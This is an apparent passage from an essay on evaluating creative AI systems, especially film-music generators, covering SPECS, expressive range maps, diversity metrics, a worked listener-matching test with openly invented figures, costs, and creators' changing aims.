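The order of the steps matters because a developer who sees the results first can choose whichever criterion favours the model. The definition of creativity matters too. *Let's FACE it. Finnish Poetry Generation with Aesthetics and Framing* (2019) followed SPECS to evaluate a program that writes poems, and chose a theory in which creativity can include explaining the work as well as producing it. For film music, an evaluator could replace "What is creativity?" with "What should this music do to the audience?", since components of creativity such as general intellect are little help in judging whether a clip is frightening.

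SPECS can take a lot of time, which *Modelling Creativity* recognises as a problem for developers who need frequent feedback. *An institutional approach to computational social creativity* (2016) notes that SPECS could also be criticised for being so abstract that it simply describes good practice in any empirical study. But the scarcity of published questionnaires for music listening tests suggests that not all studies follow this practice.

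### Mapping what a system can produce

Gillian Smith and Jim Whitehead introduced expressive range analysis in 2010 for programs that generate video game levels. A researcher picks two measurable properties, generates a large number of levels and plots them on a grid, which shows which combinations the program makes often and which it rarely or never makes. For piano music, the axes could be tempo and dissonance. If only 12 of 10,000 clips were both slow and dissonant, a composer who wanted to convey dread would probably have trouble finding a suitable clip. "Expressive" here refers to variety, and the grid does not show whether any clip conveys a feeling.

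*Measuring Diversity in Co-creative Image Generation* (2024) builds on work about variety in game generators. It argues that image generators also need a measure of variety alongside quality, because varied options may help users rethink what they want. But a map of a system's default output can be misleading, because the system may do much more on request. *DIMCIM* (2025) therefore measures both whether an image model varies its pictures without being asked and whether it can produce particular variations when a prompt requests them. It found a trade-off between the two, so a narrow default range does not prove that a model will fail an unusual request.

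These maps need computing time but no listeners. Their weakness is that a computer has to measure the properties, and its measurements can differ from people's judgements. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) found that the Vendi Score, even with suitable embeddings, matched people's judgements of variety only about 65 per cent of the time. A map is therefore most useful for choosing which moods to test with people.

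### An example: music for film scenes

Suppose a company has trained a new version of a model that writes film music. It could ask people which version they prefer overall, as researchers often do. For *FilmComposer* (2025), 51 people, including 18 film-music professionals, compared three systems on aspects such as musicality and fit with the video, and more than 60 per cent preferred FilmComposer on each. Other tests are much smaller. In *Video-Guided Text-to-Music Generation Using Public Domain Movie Collections* (2025), 15 people each rated music for two of ten film clips. That is about three people per clip, too few to tell whether a system handles fear worse than joy.

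The company could instead run the following test, in which all the numbers are invented.

Filmmakers supply 48 short scenes and write a sentence about what the music should do in each, such as "The audience should dread what is behind the door while the girl stays cheerful." The company also shows the scenes to a few people without sound, because a scene that is already frightening in silence is an easy test of the music. Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (2025), in *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media*, did this with ten people to find out which emotions each video already conveyed.

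The scenes cover four moods, with twelve scenes each for warmth, excitement, sadness and dread. A map of the model's output has shown that dread is rare there. The dread scenes test the same thing as asking an image generator for pictures that aren't pretty, because a model that always produces broadly appealing output will fail both tests.

Twenty-four composers use the tool because, as the trial with live musicians showed, some problems appear only in use and a test of automatic output would miss them. Each composer writes music for two film scenes with both versions of the model, in random order, with 20 minutes per piece. The films' original music serves as a human baseline.

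Ten people who watch such films hear each piece without knowing who or what made it. They then see four silent scenes, one for each mood, and choose the one the piece was written for. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The four scenes have a similar pace and setting, because otherwise listeners could match fast music to fast editing without noticing the mood.

The company may train the model on predicted preferences or an emotion-recognition score, but it never trains on the matching test or uses that test to choose between training runs. It uses new scenes the next time it runs the test.

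The table shows how often listeners chose the right scene.

| Mood | Share of customers' requests | Old version | New version | Original film music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 40% | 60% | 72% | 80% |
| Excitement | 30% | 58% | 70% | 76% |
| Sadness | 20% | 62% | 74% | 82% |
| Dread | 10% | 55% | 30% | 70% |
| Average, weighted by requests | | 59% | 68% | 78% |

The new version looks clearly better on average, but listeners now recognise dread in its music only slightly more often than they would by guessing. Giving each mood equal weight would not reveal this, because the average would still rise, from 58.75 to 61.5 per cent. Listeners can recognise dread in these scenes with the original music, so the test is not too hard.

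Each percentage for a single mood comes from 120 answers. If the answers were independent, the 25-point fall would have a margin of error of about 12 points. But listeners judged the same 12 scenes, so the company should also check that the fall occurs in most scenes rather than coming from two or three bad pieces.

The company then needs to know why the new version fails. It could generate a few hundred clips for the dread scenes and test the most promising ones with listeners. If some work, the model can write music for these scenes, and the composers need a better way to find it. If none do, changing the interface is unlikely to help, and the company could try training the model on more frightening music.

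The matching test shows whether listeners recognise dread, not whether they feel it, so for some scenes the company should also play the music with the film and ask viewers how they felt. Fišer and colleagues did this with 88 viewers, who found AI soundtracks more arousing than human ones but about equally pleasant. Higher arousal could help the study's video of a boy handling an axe but hurt its time-lapse of the night sky, so an average over all the videos does not show which soundtracks suited their scenes.

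### Is this too slow and expensive?

The matching test needs 1,440 answers. If each takes a minute and listeners earn $13 an hour, which is within the range that Vafa and colleagues paid, the answers cost about $310. The composers work for 32 hours, which costs $1,600 at an assumed $50 an hour. The total is small compared with the cost of training a large model, but it leaves out the time needed to find scenes, recruit people and run the sessions. Louie and colleagues spent only $1,300 on gift credits for their composers, but the sessions took about 45 hours in total.

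Time is therefore the more serious objection, because a test with composers takes weeks and developers may want feedback several times a day. They can use automatic scores for daily work and test only the last few candidates with people. Each full test also shows whether the automatic scores still match listeners' judgments.

Researchers have also proposed ways to automate the human test. Louie and colleagues suggest that programs could learn to imitate composers and listeners and then help train new models and interfaces. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) proposes automatic measures of value, novelty and surprise, and suggests using them as training objectives too. Training on such scores may well improve a model, but developers who do this still need a separate test with people.

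Leaving makers out of the evaluation can also hide work that they will have to do later. Video makers interviewed for *VidTune* (2026) said that reviewing generated music took a long time, partly because they had to listen to a whole piece to find the section that fitted their scene. A model that produces one suitable clip in 50 may do well when researchers judge only the clip the maker kept. Researchers would see the extra work if they recorded how long makers worked and how many clips they rejected.

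### When the aim changes during the work

A fixed brief suits commissioned film music better than exploratory work. According to experts quoted in *reComposer* (2026), people who work with image generators often discover and develop their goal by looking at intermediate results. A composer in Louie and colleagues' study said a random phrase had taken the music in a direction they would not otherwise have chosen.

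Evaluators can allow for such changes by asking about the aim more than once. In a small study for *IdeaBlocks* (2025), seven participants were asked to state their current intention each time they used an image generator. After seeing the result, they said whether it matched. The study collected 158 of these records, each with an intention stated before the participant could adjust it to fit the image.

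Creators may also be sure of some parts of a work and undecided about others. *Creative Intent as an Evolving Shared State* (2026) describes a video tool in which creators confirm the parts they want to keep, while the AI suggests ideas for the rest. Evaluators could check whether the confirmed parts survive and judge the suggestions separately. The tool preserved confirmed ideas better than the comparison system, but it still did not preserve them consistently.

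For the film composer, evaluators could test the finished piece against both the original brief and the aim the composer ended up with. Suppose the brief was to convey dread, but the composer kept a clip because it made the killer seem pitiable. Listeners can then judge whether the piece conveys dread and whether it makes the killer seem pitiable. Evaluators should report the two results separately, because a composer can describe the final aim to fit whatever the model produced. A model that often meets the final aim but rarely the original one may be a good source of ideas but a poor choice for a composer whose director insists on the original brief.

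Some artists cannot or do not want to state an aim at any stage, and others want listeners to disagree about what a piece means. A matching test would penalise deliberate ambiguity. For this kind of work, evaluators can ask makers whether the tool helped them and ask audiences to describe in their own words what they heard. *ToMigo* (2026), a study of a design tool, separates three questions that would be useful here: whether the tool helps people develop an intention, communicate it, and get a result that matches it.
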